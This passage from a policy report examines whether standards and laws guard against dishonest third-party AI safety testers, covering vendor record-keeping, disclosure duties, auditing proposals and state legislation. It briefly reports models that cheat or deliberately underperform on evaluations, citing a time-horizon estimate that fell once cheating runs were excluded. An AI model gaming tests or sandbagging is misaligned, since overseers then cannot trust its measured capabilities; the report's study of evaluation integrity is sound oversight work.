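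First, the vendor would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the actual network settings, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether the run shared any systems with other clients. Second, if the vendor found a serious fault in an environment used in a client's test, it would have to tell that client, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. Third, the client could ask the vendor to check all its past runs against the faulty set-up and say which ones the fault affected.

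The third right depends on the first. If the vendor hasn't kept good records, it may have deleted the logs or failed to note which runs used which version. It would then have to reconstruct everything by hand.

This proposal deals mainly with honest mistakes. A vendor that has falsified a result is unlikely to report itself, and a client that doesn't know about the falsification can't enforce a duty to disclose it. But the proposal could help if the vendor's managers are honest and discover that an employee or an intruder has tampered with results. Every client would then want to know which of its tests that person had access to. The vendor could answer only if it had recorded who handled each run and each set of ratings, and the commentary's list doesn't include that record.

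### Do standards and laws cover a dishonest tester?

Most recent standards and laws focus more on testers that are too close to the developer than on testers that deceive it. Charnock and colleagues write that AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. They quote one condition, that testers must have enough technical access.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report what they tested, how, with what budget and what might have distorted the result. Its list of distortions includes broken tasks and models that cheat or deliberately underperform, but not dishonest evaluators. It also shows how much a result can depend on an evaluator's judgement. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six after people reviewed the runs and excluded those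 in which the model had cheated.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Its proposal for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation comes closest to dealing with a corrupt tester.

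Security guidance has a similar gap. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of giving evaluators access, including model theft and stolen passwords, but not falsified reports.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must certify the results by signing the report, which at least makes a named person responsible for it.

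But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, so a firm that sells safety ratings would not normally be the auditor. The Act bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that innocently repeated a vendor's false result might therefore not violate the ban. Unlike the new system in Gujarat, the audit rules do not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

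California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says these organizations must have expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. His office announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that the two lawmakers were amending SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, to work together to set standards for independent assessments. Independence from the developer removes one motive for a false report, but an organisation could still take money from one of the developer's rivals.
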